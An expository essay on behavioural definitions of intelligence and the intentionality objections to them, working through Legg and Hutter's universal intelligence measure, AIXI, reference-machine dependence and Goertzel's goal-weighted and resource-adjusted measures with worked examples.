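# Behavioural definitions of intelligence and the question of intentionality

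## What a behavioural definition of intelligence says and the two objections to it

A behavioural definition of intelligence refers only to how a system responds to its inputs, not to how it works inside. In the usual version, a system is intelligent to the degree that it acts on its surroundings to its own advantage, or achieves its goals in many different surroundings. Psychologists came to this idea by thinking mostly about people. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) favour it because it applies to a machine or a fly as readily as to a child.

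Two objections to the behavioural definition concern intentionality, the philosophers' term for the way beliefs and desires are about something. The first is that "goal" and "advantage" already involve intentionality, so the definition is not behavioural. The second is that intentionality adds nothing to a description of the behaviour and how well it succeeds.

### Acting to one's advantage

The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and their own field, and the idea of advantage recurs throughout. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, described a faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances. Rudolf Pintner defined intelligence as the ability to adapt adequately to relatively new situations. For David Wechsler, whose tests later became the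 standard ones, it was the capacity to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment. Robert Sternberg defines it as skill in getting whatever you want from life, which for one person means good grades and for another a career in basketball. Louis Thurstone wrote that an intelligent creature can hold back an instinctive response, rework it by imagined trial and error, and then act "to the advantage of the individual as a social animal". The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam, in *What is intelligent life?*, similarly say that other species rely on warm down or sharp teeth to solve problems, while people think and then change their environment to suit themselves.

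AI researchers tend to speak of goals instead. McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". David Fogel counts any system as intelligent if it generates adaptive behaviour to meet goals in a range of environments. James Albus defined intelligence as acting appropriately in an uncertain environment. An action is appropriate if it raises the probability of success, and success means achieving subgoals that support the system's ultimate goal. Albus's definition therefore depends on the ultimate goal but does not explain what gives a system one.

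In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) argue that if an individual succeeds or profits, there must be some objective by which to count the success. Their working definition is "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they turn into a mathematical measure called universal intelligence.

A definition can mention goals and still not be behavioural. Wechsler's includes rational thought and McCarthy's refers to the computational part of achieving goals, so both point to something inside the system. Legg and Hutter leave out such references. A statement signed by 52 experts lists reasoning, planning and learning from experience; Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of capacities like these, whichever ones a given system has. The AI researcher R. R. Gudwin proposed judging systems by their architecture and algorithms,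 but Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside. In *Conceptions of Intelligence*, Sternberg (1986) sorted two dozen definitions by whether they locate intelligence in the individual, in the environment or in the interaction between them, and a behavioural definition relies only on the interaction.

Behavioural definitions leave out inner workings because a definition that names them is likely to favour one species over others, living things over machines, or one mechanism over another that does the same job. To avoid these biases, the philosopher Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, calls a system intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, general, flexible, adaptive and goal-directed. Flexible behaviour, for example, changes appropriately when circumstances change. But goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that is appropriate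 "in light of goals S plausibly possesses", where S is the system, and attributing goals to S goes beyond describing what it does. This problem also affects the other three features, because Coelho Mollo takes goal-directedness to be the most primitive of the four and holds that one can assess the others only in light of a system's needs and goals.

James Drever's *A Dictionary of Psychology* (1952) defines intelligence more strictly, as present in its lowest terms where a creature "is aware, however dimly, of the relevance of his behaviour to an objective". On this view, a creature that reliably got what it needed without any awareness that its behaviour helped would not be intelligent. Legg and Hutter remark that Drever's entry has many similarities to their definition, and they gloss this clause as an emphasis on choosing actions to achieve an objective. Their gloss omits awareness, the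 only part of the clause that would exclude a well-made device. Drever also gives a formula much closer to theirs, the capacity to meet novel situations with new adaptive responses. A machine that adapted to novelty without awareness would satisfy that formula but not the clause about awareness.

### What intentionality is

Franz Brentano brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of minds and mental states to be about, represent or stand for things. For example, a belief that it is raining is about the weather. The word goes back to the Latin *tendere* and is based on the image of a mind aiming at objects as an archer aims at targets.

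Unlike an ordinary relation, this aiming does not require its object to exist. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, both of them must exist, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never lived. Similarly, an alchemist can have the goal of finding the philosopher's stone, though no such stone exists. It also matters how a person thinks of the object. Somebody can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is, even though both are names for Venus. Similarly, a detective may have the goal of finding the murderer but not of finding her brother, even if her brother is the murderer.

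Intentionality is easy to confuse with intending, but an intention is only one of many mental states that have intentionality. Hopes and fears have it too, even though people don't fear things on purpose. Intentionality also differs from consciousness, since a person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France. It differs from understanding as well, since a printed sentence can be about dinosaurs because of whoever wrote it, without there being any understanding in the page itself.

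Drever's clause combines intentionality, consciousness and understanding. An awareness of how one's behaviour bears on an objective is about something, is presumably conscious, and amounts to a slight grasp of means and ends. A definition could require a creature to have states that are about its objective without also requiring consciousness or understanding, and the two objections concern only that weaker requirement.

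### The two objections and the dilemma they form

The presupposition objection is that a behavioural definition contains the very thing it claims to do without:

1. A behavioural definition may mention only what a system receives and what it does.
2. The definitions say that an intelligent system achieves its goals, or acts to its advantage.
3. To have a goal is to aim at some state of affairs, which may never come about. This is intentionality.
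4. A record of what a system receives and does contains no such aiming.
5. The definitions therefore refer to something besides behaviour.

Legg and Hutter supply part of this when they infer an objective from success. The fourth premise is the most open to attack. Perhaps having a goal is just responding in a certain pattern, such as trying one route after another until some condition holds. The record would then contain the goal even if no entry identified it, just as a list of chess moves can contain a checkmate that isn't marked.

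The philosopher Roderick Chisholm denied that a reduction of this kind is possible. Simpson, in *Brentano y Quine*, gives W. V. Quine's summary of the claim, which is that intentional vocabulary cannot be eliminated by analysing it into other terms. One successful reduction would refute Chisholm, but the attempts have run into problems. Some start from the simple sense in which smoke means fire, and Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, reports that these theories have had great difficulty with misrepresentation. They have to explain how a belief can be false or an attempt can fail, even though smoke cannot be mistaken about fire.

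The redundancy objection comes from the other side:

1. Suppose that somebody has a full account of how a system responds in every situation, and of how well each response succeeds.
2. If intentionality makes a difference to performance, the difference is already in the account.
3. If it makes no difference, it cannot help anybody to measure or predict what the system does.
4. Either way, calling the system intentional adds nothing.

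Legg and Hutter answer John Searle, who held that a system could appear intelligent without understanding anything, by arguing that understanding matters only as far as it affects measurable performance. They argue the same about consciousness, and the argument also applies to intentionality. They add that they are not denying that such things exist. Their aim is to build powerful and flexible machines, and someone with another aim might care about a difference that does not affect measured performance. Vastola (2025), in *What is intelligence?*, is more dismissive and lists the complaint that AI models lack intentionality among the "dumb objections" of philosophers. An essay from the Long Now Foundation describes critics at the opposite extreme, who think a model can only ever be a simulacrum of an intelligent entity, whatever it does.

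The weakest part of the redundancy objection is its first premise, which assumes a complete account of the system's behaviour. Nobody has such an account of any interesting system. An observer sees a finite stretch of behaviour and has to guess the rest, and "it is trying to get out" may be the best short guess available. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, builds on this use of intentional vocabulary. The premise also uses the word "succeeds", which requires a standard of success. If that standard is the system's goal, the supposedly complete account of behaviour already relies on the term "goal", which the presupposition objection calls into question.

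The behavioural definition therefore faces a dilemma over how to read "advantage". Suppose a system's advantage is getting what it wants, as Sternberg explicitly says of people. Two students each hand in a blank exam paper. One hoped to pass, and the other hoped to fail, leave school and play basketball. They behaved alike, yet by Sternberg's definition the second showed more skill. Anyone who applies the definition has to know what the students want, so it is not purely behavioural. A defender can answer that the students' behaviour outside the exam room would reveal what they want. Often it would, but whether it always must is the question disputed in the fourth premise of the presupposition objection.

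Suppose instead that advantage is a condition an observer can check without asking what anybody wants, such as survival or a room at twenty degrees. A thermostat then acts to its advantage every time it switches the heating on. The definition therefore seems to cover mechanisms too, which are systems we can describe fully by how they respond to their inputs, without mentioning goals. Legg and Hutter similarly note, in discussing animal tests, that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success.

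Vastola accepts this result, holding that intelligence is a matter of degree and that machines, animals and even single cells all have some of it. Coelho Mollo objects that saying a bacterium has a little intelligence adds hardly anything, for a scientist, to the claim that it has some form of cognition. Coelho Mollo prefers a vague threshold of generality and flexibility. This excludes thermostats, but only because they do so little. A device that regulated a thousand things in changing conditions would come closer to the threshold, but its breadth would not settle whether it had begun to pursue anything.

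### Three questions that people run together

Asking whether something is intelligent can mean asking how intelligent it is. Legg and Hutter's measure gives a score even to an agent that acts at random. But intelligence may not be a single quantity. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) describes a "linear model" that places all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Vastola quotes, compares the idea to an "athletic quotient" that would identify the gold medallist in every Olympic sport. This dispute is about measurement, and both sides can argue it without mentioning intentionality.

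An intelligence score does not show whether a system is an agent in the sense of something that pursues goals. In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent is whatever sends actions to an environment and receives perceptions from it, so a thermostat could qualify before it is scored. They consider a system that might be intelligent in an abstract sense while having no objective, but set it aside because its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence.

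A further question is whether a system's goals are its own. A dog that rolls over for a biscuit is doing a trick its trainer chose, but the desire for the biscuit is its own. Legg and Hutter use a similar arrangement for machines. The environment sends the agent a number, called the reward, that indicates how good its present situation is, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. They concede that reward is strictly an interpretation of the state of the environment, and that in humans this interpretation is internal, as with the pain of touching something hot. In their set-up it comes from outside the agent. The agent can still be scored this way, but the external source matters a good deal if intelligence means acting to one's *own* advantage.

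Skill at a task and having goals of one's own don't always go together. A dog plainly wants things for itself but can't play chess. A chess program can beat every human player, yet whether it pursues anything remains an open question. If it does pursue victory, its programmers chose that goal for it.

To avoid the dilemma, a behavioural criterion would have to identify a system's goal from its responses, without relying on what the system wants or on a goal the tester supplied. It could not treat every outcome as a goal, because a river reaches the sea without trying to. It would have to allow for failure, since a fox can hunt hard and still go hungry. It would also have to draw a line somewhere between a thermostat and a person, or its proponents would have to explain why no line is needed.

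If Desmond and Haslam are right that people see intelligence where behaviour surprises them, ordinary judgement will not help much in placing that line. People admire the ground squirrel that chews a rattlesnake's discarded skin and rubs it on its body to disguise its scent, but not the same squirrel when it freezes in front of a car, although freezing is a fixed response that usually saves it from predators. They stop crediting ants with intelligence once they learn that ants follow preprogrammed responses to pheromones, even though the ants' behaviour has not changed. A criterion would need better support than this. The redundancy objection suggests that sorting systems into agents and mechanisms would have to help predict what they will do in untested situations.

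## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure

Legg and Hutter avoid the question of what a system wants by giving it a goal. They imagine placing the system in every environment that a computer could simulate, each of which gives reward for some behaviour. They then add up the reward the system collects, giving more weight to simpler environments. The result, written Υ (the Greek capital upsilon), is a single number that depends only on what the system does.

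### How the measure works

In this framework, an agent and an environment take turns sending each other symbols. The environment goes first, sending an observation *o* and a reward *r*, a number from 0 to 1. For example, it might send "warm" with a reward of 1.0, or "hot" with a reward of 0.3. The agent then sends an action *a*, such as "left" or "right", and the next cycle begins. The history is the sequence of everything sent so far, o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂...

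The agent, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action for every history. For example, π(a₃ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) is the probability that the agent chooses a₃ in the third cycle, given what came before. Later papers usually call this rule a policy. Legg and Hutter put no restrictions on it, and their examples include a person pushing buttons and an algorithm that prints the digits of the square root of *e*. The environment, written μ, is a rule of the same type that gives the probability of each observation and reward.

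Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. A player who kept count of the results could notice if the coins were biased and change the guess.

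An agent's success in an environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there, written V(π, μ). Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another spends 80 cycles exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first has about 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 cycles the second is ahead, with 936 against about 900. A standard remedy is to discount future rewards by a fixed percentage per cycle, but an agent that discounts by 5% plans only about 20 cycles ahead, and some tasks need a longer horizon. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. How much it matters to learn quickly then depends on whether an environment gives most of its reward early or late.

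Legg and Hutter want the widest possible range of environments, but most conceivable environments have no finite description, so nobody could run a test in them. They therefore define a set, E, of every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate and whose total reward stays within the limit. E includes games of chance, because a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss even though it can't predict the result.

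E is infinite, so its members can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that also fits the four numbers but continues with 58, an answer that would be marked wrong on a test.

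Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A long random string usually has no program much shorter than itself. An environment μ gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a complexity of 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth.

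Putting these together gives the measure:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Υ is the sum, over all environments, of the agent's expected total reward multiplied by the environment's weight. The weights add up to at most 1, so Υ is also at most 1. Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer it as a definition of intelligence, which a practical test could approximate by running an agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments.

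The sum over many environments matters because success in one may be luck. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to a $10 note and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note, and the game continues with another. By the thirteenth round a sensible player says yes every time, but in that round the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proves that no single deterministic environment can measure intelligence. For any deterministic agent, a policy that ignores all its inputs can earn the same total in that environment by playing back the actions the agent would have taken.

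### How some simple agents rank

Legg and Hutter put the random agent near the bottom because it doesn't exploit even simple regularities. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low. It plays chess extremely well, but chess is a fairly complex environment, so it has a small weight, and Deep Blue can't do anything else.

A very basic learner beats both. It keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it picks the action with the highest average, and otherwise it acts at random. This lets it exploit some structure in almost any environment.

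But the basic learner fails in an environment that rewards alternating between two actions, "up" and "down". In cycle k, the agent receives a reward of 2^(−k) if its last action differed from the one before, and nothing otherwise. The basic learner tracks how much reward each action brings, but neither action is better. An agent whose table covers the last two cycles can learn to alternate, so Legg and Hutter rank it higher.

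Both learners look only one reward ahead, which lets them down on a playground slide. In cycle k, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of 2^(−k−4), or climb for nothing. Once at the top, it slides down in the next cycle whatever it does, and a slide in cycle k pays 2^(−k). The rewards over two cycles, in units of 2^(−k), are:

- Resting twice earns 1/16 + 1/32, or about 0.094.
- Climbing and then sliding earns 0 + 1/2, or 0.5.

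An agent that only considers the next reward rests, because 1/16 is more than 0. An agent that adds its estimates of the next two rewards climbs. If the first choice pays out at k = 1, resting forever earns 1/16 in total, and climbing and sliding forever earns 1/3. Legg and Hutter therefore rank the agent that looks two rewards ahead above the other learners.

Their arguments for this order are informal. For instance, a bigger table takes longer to fill, so the agent with the longer memory may lose early rewards in environments where the basic learner does well. They acknowledge that it is usually hard to tell which of two more complex agents scores higher. They don't know where humans would rank, and suggest that people might not score much better than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain specialises in handling human senses.

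AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest possible Υ because it maximises expected reward using the same weights as Υ. It considers every program that could be generating its inputs, counts shorter programs as more probable, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Hutter explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that AIXI learns by eliminating programs that are inconsistent with its history. Nobody could build AIXI, since it requires infinite computation.

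AIXI has the highest average score across environments, but other agents can outscore it in particular ones. Bill Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that agents that start with knowledge of Earth do better there than AIXI, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI.

### Whose goal the agent achieves

Suppose we add a mirror image of the alternating environment, which gives a reward of 2^(−k) for repeating an action and nothing for changing it. Rewards can't start before cycle 3, because the agent's second action is the first that can repeat or change an earlier one. The maximum total reward in either environment is therefore 1/4. The table compares two fixed policies with a learner that starts by changing its action once, then keeps changing if that was rewarded or switches to repeating if it wasn't.

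| Policy | Environment that pays for changing | Environment that pays for repeating | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always change | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Always repeat | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Learn from the reward | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |

The fixed alternator succeeds in one environment and fails in the other, although it does the same thing in both. No policy that ignores reward can get a sum above 1/4, because exactly one of the two environments gives a reward in each cycle. The learner misses one reward in the mirror-image environment but does better overall.

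Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, prove a general version of this. They allow rewards from −1 to 1, with negative rewards acting as punishments, and pair each environment with a dual that reverses the sign of every reward. A policy that ignores reward behaves identically in both, so its total reward in one is the negative of its total in the other. If each environment has the same weight as its dual, every such policy has a Υ of 0. A beaver that ignored reward and built a perfect lodge in every environment would therefore get the same score as a machine that only ever pressed one button.

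Υ therefore measures how well a system responds to a reward that somebody else has set. This partly answers the presupposition objection, since the formula doesn't refer to anything the system aims at. But to apply the formula to an animal, a tester has to decide which of its inputs is the reward. Legg and Hutter note that experimenters can't explain a task to an animal, so they guide it with something like food. That works only if the animal wants the food. A dog that has just eaten may ignore the biscuits and score badly without being any less intelligent, so the tester has to know what the dog wants to correct the score.

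A similar problem arises with negative scores. Alexander and Hutter define the dual of an agent as one that treats rewards as punishments and punishments as rewards. If an agent is good at collecting reward, its dual is equally good at collecting punishment, and the dual's score is equally far below zero. They compare this to getting every question wrong on a true-false test, which is as hard as getting every question right and may be deliberate. They suggest that one could ignore the minus sign and count such an agent as intelligent, "if mathematical functions could have desires". They treat the scores with and without the sign as equally valid measures, the first of performance and the second of the ability to push reward to either extreme. As with the student who hands in a blank exam paper hoping to fail, the score doesn't show whether the agent is failing at the tester's goal or succeeding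 at its own.

Legg and Hutter place reward outside the agent, even though they concede that it is only an interpretation of the environment's state, because an agent in full control of its own reward could give itself the maximum all the time. They compare this to a person taking drugs. They say a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the environment's state and rewards the agent accordingly, but they treat this system as part of the environment because that is sufficient for their purposes.

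### Why every policy gets a score

Legg and Hutter say that their definition applies to any system that can receive and generate information "with view to achieving goals". Their formula does not include this condition, and Υ has a value for every policy, including the one that prints the digits of the square root of *e*. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that, with rewards from 0 to 1, every score is strictly between 0 and 1, because one environment in the sum always gives full reward and another never gives any.

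If "with view to achieving goals" is a real condition, testers need a way to tell which systems have goals before they use Υ. If the phrase is only figurative, Υ ranks systems without separating agents from mechanisms. A cut-off score wouldn't help unless there were a reason for choosing that particular score.

Leike and Hutter describe a case in which the scores split into two groups. In one environment, the agent's first action leads either to full reward forever or to no reward ever. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, no policy can score between 0.001 and 0.999. But the gap separates policies only by their first move, which has nothing to do with whether they pursue goals.

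Zero on Alexander and Hutter's measure is a more promising threshold, since every policy that ignores reward scores zero. But some policies that use reward also do. For example, an agent could toss a coin at the start of each environment to decide whether to seek reward or punishment there. Its successes and failures would cancel out, although it would respond to reward throughout.

Responding to reward also doesn't make something more than a mechanism. The learner in the table follows a rule that can be stated in one sentence without mentioning a goal. Every agent in this framework is a mechanism, because π specifies all its responses. Unlike the simple learner's responses, AIXI's can be described briefly only by referring to what they maximise. That may be a reason to describe AIXI in terms of a goal, but the reason comes from how we describe AIXI, which doesn't affect Υ.

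### Objections to the weights

The ranking depends heavily on the weights, and Leike and Hutter's proof about Pareto optimality shows that without them there would be no ranking at all. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has it. For any policy and any rival that behaves differently at some point, there is an environment that leads both to that point, then gives full reward forever for the first policy's choice and none for any other. The rival does worse in that environment, so it can't do at least as well in all of them.

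The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to using simplicity to set the weights. They welcome judging performance across many environments, but they find "simplicity" vague and know of no serious foundation for believing that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. Machine learning researchers have practical reasons to prefer simple models, such as needing less computation, but these reasons don't require the world to be simple. In the decision theory that Dominitz and Manski favour, a decision maker first rules out any option that another option beats in at least one possible environment and at least matches in the rest. There is no single best way to choose among the options that remain. This is a serious problem for Υ, because Leike and Hutter proved that the first step rules out nothing when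 the possible environments include all computable ones.

Giving all environments equal weight would not solve this problem. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) considers a finite version of the measure in which environments of the same size have equal weight and never return to an earlier state. He proves that every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. Learning is useless here because an environment's past behaviour doesn't help an agent predict its future behaviour. A measure that distinguishes good learners from bad ones must therefore give more weight to environments with some regularity. Legg and Hutter's weights do this, but Hibbard's result doesn't show that theirs are the right ones.

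Hibbard also questions whether Occam's razor should be used to weight environments. The principle favours shorter explanations of data, but the programs in Υ are the problems an agent must solve, and longer programs tend to pose harder problems, which arguably deserve more weight. Ben Goertzel's definition of intelligence, "achieving complex goals in complex environments", has this emphasis. Hibbard concedes that if there are infinitely many environments and the total weight is finite, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero as complexity increases. That supports some preference for simplicity, but it doesn't require the weight to halve with each additional bit of complexity.

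Another objection concerns the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs whose length determines K. Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that makes the new machine simulate the old one. A constant difference in K becomes a constant factor in the weights, and that factor can be huge. Hibbard shows how to build a machine that gives any chosen environment a large weight. The one-bit program "1" runs that environment, which gives it a weight of 1/2, and every other environment requires a program that starts with a long string of zeros. An agent's score is then almost exactly half its reward in the chosen environment, so Deep Blue outranks the basic learner if that environment is chess.

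Leike and Hutter show that AIXI is vulnerable too, because it relies on a reference machine to judge how probable each environment is. They construct a machine that makes AIXI almost certain that departing from a chosen policy leads to "hell", where it will never receive any reward again. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects more than a tiny amount of reward from it, so it doesn't find out whether departing from it really leads to hell. If the policy is bad enough, AIXI's score, measured with an ordinary machine, comes arbitrarily close to the minimum. And for any computable policy, even doing nothing, a machine can be chosen that puts the policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is subjective.

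Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change the ranking. They suggested limiting the machine's complexity, and expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. They also reported that natural choices of machine had little effect on the order of their simple agents. The later results don't refute this because they rely on contrived machines. Leike and Hutter agree that theirs should count as unnatural.

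It is hard to define a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily other machines can imitate them, but the calculation has no solution. Another option is to require a short translation to and from a standard machine, but somebody would have to choose the standard, and the requirement may not exclude bad machines anyway. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a machine that makes AIXI expect hell if it departs from a set policy may need only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

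Alexander and Hutter propose the more modest requirement that the machine give each environment and its dual the same complexity. This stops policies that ignore reward from scoring well by luck, but one environment and its dual could still dominate the total. They suggest that dependence on the machine may even be useful, since someone measuring chess intelligence could choose a machine on which chess environments have short programs.

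In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, Bennett (2022) traces the problem to the separation between the agent and its world. If AIXI uses one machine and the tester scores it with another, AIXI is in effect acting in one reality while its success depends on another. Bennett compares this to Descartes's separation of mind and body, and proposes starting from tasks that already include their goals. The task of winning at chess, for example, consists of all the games that the player wins. An agent learns a task by finding rules that fit the examples it has seen, and Bennett argues that it should prefer the least specific rules over those with the shortest description. He offers a proof and experiments to support this, and claims that the resulting measure is both computable and objective. But someone still has to specify the task, since a program that loses every chess game would count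 as successful if the task were to lose.

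## Definitions that name the goals, the costs or the benefit

In Legg and Hutter's measure, each environment defines both how it responds to the agent and what earns reward. A kitchen that rewards cooking and an otherwise identical kitchen that rewards cleaning therefore count as two environments. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, treats them as one environment with two goals. This makes the choice of goals explicit in the formula, so people can debate it.

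### Weights on goals

Goertzel wanted a measure closer to the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which are fairly general but specialise in particular surroundings and goals. A goal here is a function that turns a stretch of history into a reward. The agent receives the current goal as an extra input, next to its observations, and that goal determines its reward. The measure is called "pragmatic general intelligence", and Goertzel restates it in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021):

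Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(g, μ, T) · V(π, μ, g, T), summed over every environment μ, goal g and time interval T.

- ν(μ) is the weight of the environment. Legg and Hutter's simplicity weights are one possible choice.
- γ(g, μ) is the weight of the goal in that environment. Finding shade could count for a lot in a desert and for nothing in a cave.
- τ(g, μ, T) is 1 if the interval is a sensible length for judging the goal, and 0 if it isn't. An hour is long enough to judge someone's cooking but not how well they raise a child.
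- V(π, μ, g, T) is the total reward the agent can expect during the interval.

Suppose two robots work in the same house, where the only goals are finding lost objects and sweeping the floor. Each task takes a morning. One robot, the finder, is very good at finding objects and poor at sweeping, while the other, the all-rounder, is mediocre at both.

| Robot | Reward for finding | Reward for sweeping | Π if finding has weight 0.8 and sweeping 0.2 | Π if finding has weight 0.2 and sweeping 0.8 |
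| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finder | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| All-rounder | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The finder ranks higher whenever finding has a weight above 3/7. If the family stops losing its keys, the weight falls below that and the ranking changes, even though both robots behave as before.

Whoever sets γ fixes the goals. As with Υ, the presupposition objection applies to the choice of weights rather than to the formula itself, because that choice reflects what somebody cares about. This causes little trouble with a robot that takes orders, but nobody can give a crow a goal as an input. Goertzel describes a method for estimating the measure by observing real animals and machines, and an observer who used it on a crow would have to choose the weights. If the weights reflect the observer's interests, the crow may score badly because it is pursuing other goals. To choose weights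 that reflect the crow's interests, the observer must already know what the crow is after.

### Whether efficiency is part of intelligence

A second version of the measure, "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", also accounts for the computing resources the agent uses. It combines time, memory and energy into one number, Q, and η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses that amount. It multiplies each term of the sum by η(Q)/Q and adds up the results over every possible Q. If the finder always uses 10 units and the all-rounder always uses 4, the finder's 0.76 becomes 0.076 and the all-rounder's 0.50 becomes 0.125, so the all-rounder now ranks higher even when finding matters most.

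*The General Theory of General Intelligence* also defines "intellectual breadth" as the entropy of these cost-adjusted scores, which measures how evenly they are spread over tasks. With equal weights on the two goals, the all-rounder has a breadth of 1 bit and the finder about 0.68 bits. A robot that earned only 0.01 at each task for the same cost would also have a breadth of 1 bit, so breadth needs to be read alongside a measure of success.

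Other researchers also include resources in their definitions. In Legg and Hutter's collection, Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Pei Wang defines it as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. According to an entry on the Alignment Forum, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defines it as efficient optimization of the world, across many domains, according to the agent's own preferences. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the same idea of efficient optimization. The presupposition objection applies directly to Yudkowsky's version, because the agent's preferences fix the goal.

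Legg and Hutter argue against including resources in a definition of intelligence. They say limited computation seems to be an unavoidable part of reality, so the definition doesn't need to mention it. They add that we don't normally judge how intelligent something is relative to the resources it uses.

The argument from reality works if slow thinking leads to worse results. A driver who takes a minute to decide whether to brake will crash, and the crash will count against the driver under a definition based on success. But in Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment doesn't change until the agent acts. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that two agents that act identically get the same Υ even if one needs infinitely more computation. For the limits of reality to affect the score, a tester would have to use environments that keep changing while the agent thinks.

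Ordinary judgement only partly supports the claim that we ignore resources. If two students get the same exam mark and one finishes in half the time, many people will think the faster student is cleverer, but nobody will think a student is cleverer for using less energy. Time seems to matter more than energy, but Goertzel's Q combines them.

Dividing by resource use also gives odd results. A trivial device that earns a reward of 0.01 using 0.001 units scores 10, while a person who earns 0.9 using 100 units scores 0.009. The formula also favours erratic systems, because it averages 1/Q. A robot that uses 1 unit half the time and 19 units the other half has the same average resource use as one that always uses 10, but if they earn the same reward, the erratic robot scores more than five times as high. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* suggests treating low resource use as a separate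 objective and comparing systems on both reward and resource use. The trivial device would then use fewer resources than the person but earn less reward, and neither would have to rank above the other.

Including resource use also makes the definition less behavioural. A record of what a system receives and does may not show how much memory or energy it used, so two robots with the same policy can have different efficiency scores. Anyone who thinks the more efficient robot is more intelligent must reject the idea that behaviour and its success determine how intelligent a system is. This doesn't show that the record leaves out intentionality, since a tester can measure energy use without asking what the robot is thinking about.

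### Goals that a system plausibly has

Coelho Mollo's account requires a system to show four kinds of behaviour often enough, and it neither assigns goals nor calculates a score. All four kinds depend on what is appropriate. General behaviour is appropriate in a variety of circumstances, and flexible behaviour changes appropriately when circumstances are changed, novel or uncertain. Adaptive behaviour changes appropriately in light of the system's previous interactions with the world, and goal-directed behaviour is appropriate in light of goals the system plausibly has.

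The phrase "often enough" rules out systems that succeed only once or twice by luck, and the requirement of generality rules out a program that can only recognise objects in pictures. Coelho Mollo offers these criteria as symptoms of intelligence and expects them to fail in some unusual cases. For example, a patient with locked-in syndrome can't show intelligent behaviour, so the patient's intelligence has to be judged on other grounds, such as how people typically behave.

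Whether behaviour is appropriate depends on the goal. Suppose a cat sits by a closed door for an hour. This is sensible if the cat wants to go out and has learned that somebody will come, but a waste of time if it wants the food in another room. An observer can test these explanations by opening the door or moving the food, but the criteria don't specify how much evidence makes a goal plausible.

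The standard here is the system's own goals, which an observer has to work out. This avoids scoring a crow by somebody else's priorities, but the presupposition objection now applies to the word "plausibly". Coelho Mollo calls the account purely behavioural, which is true only if behaviour is enough to show which goals a system has.

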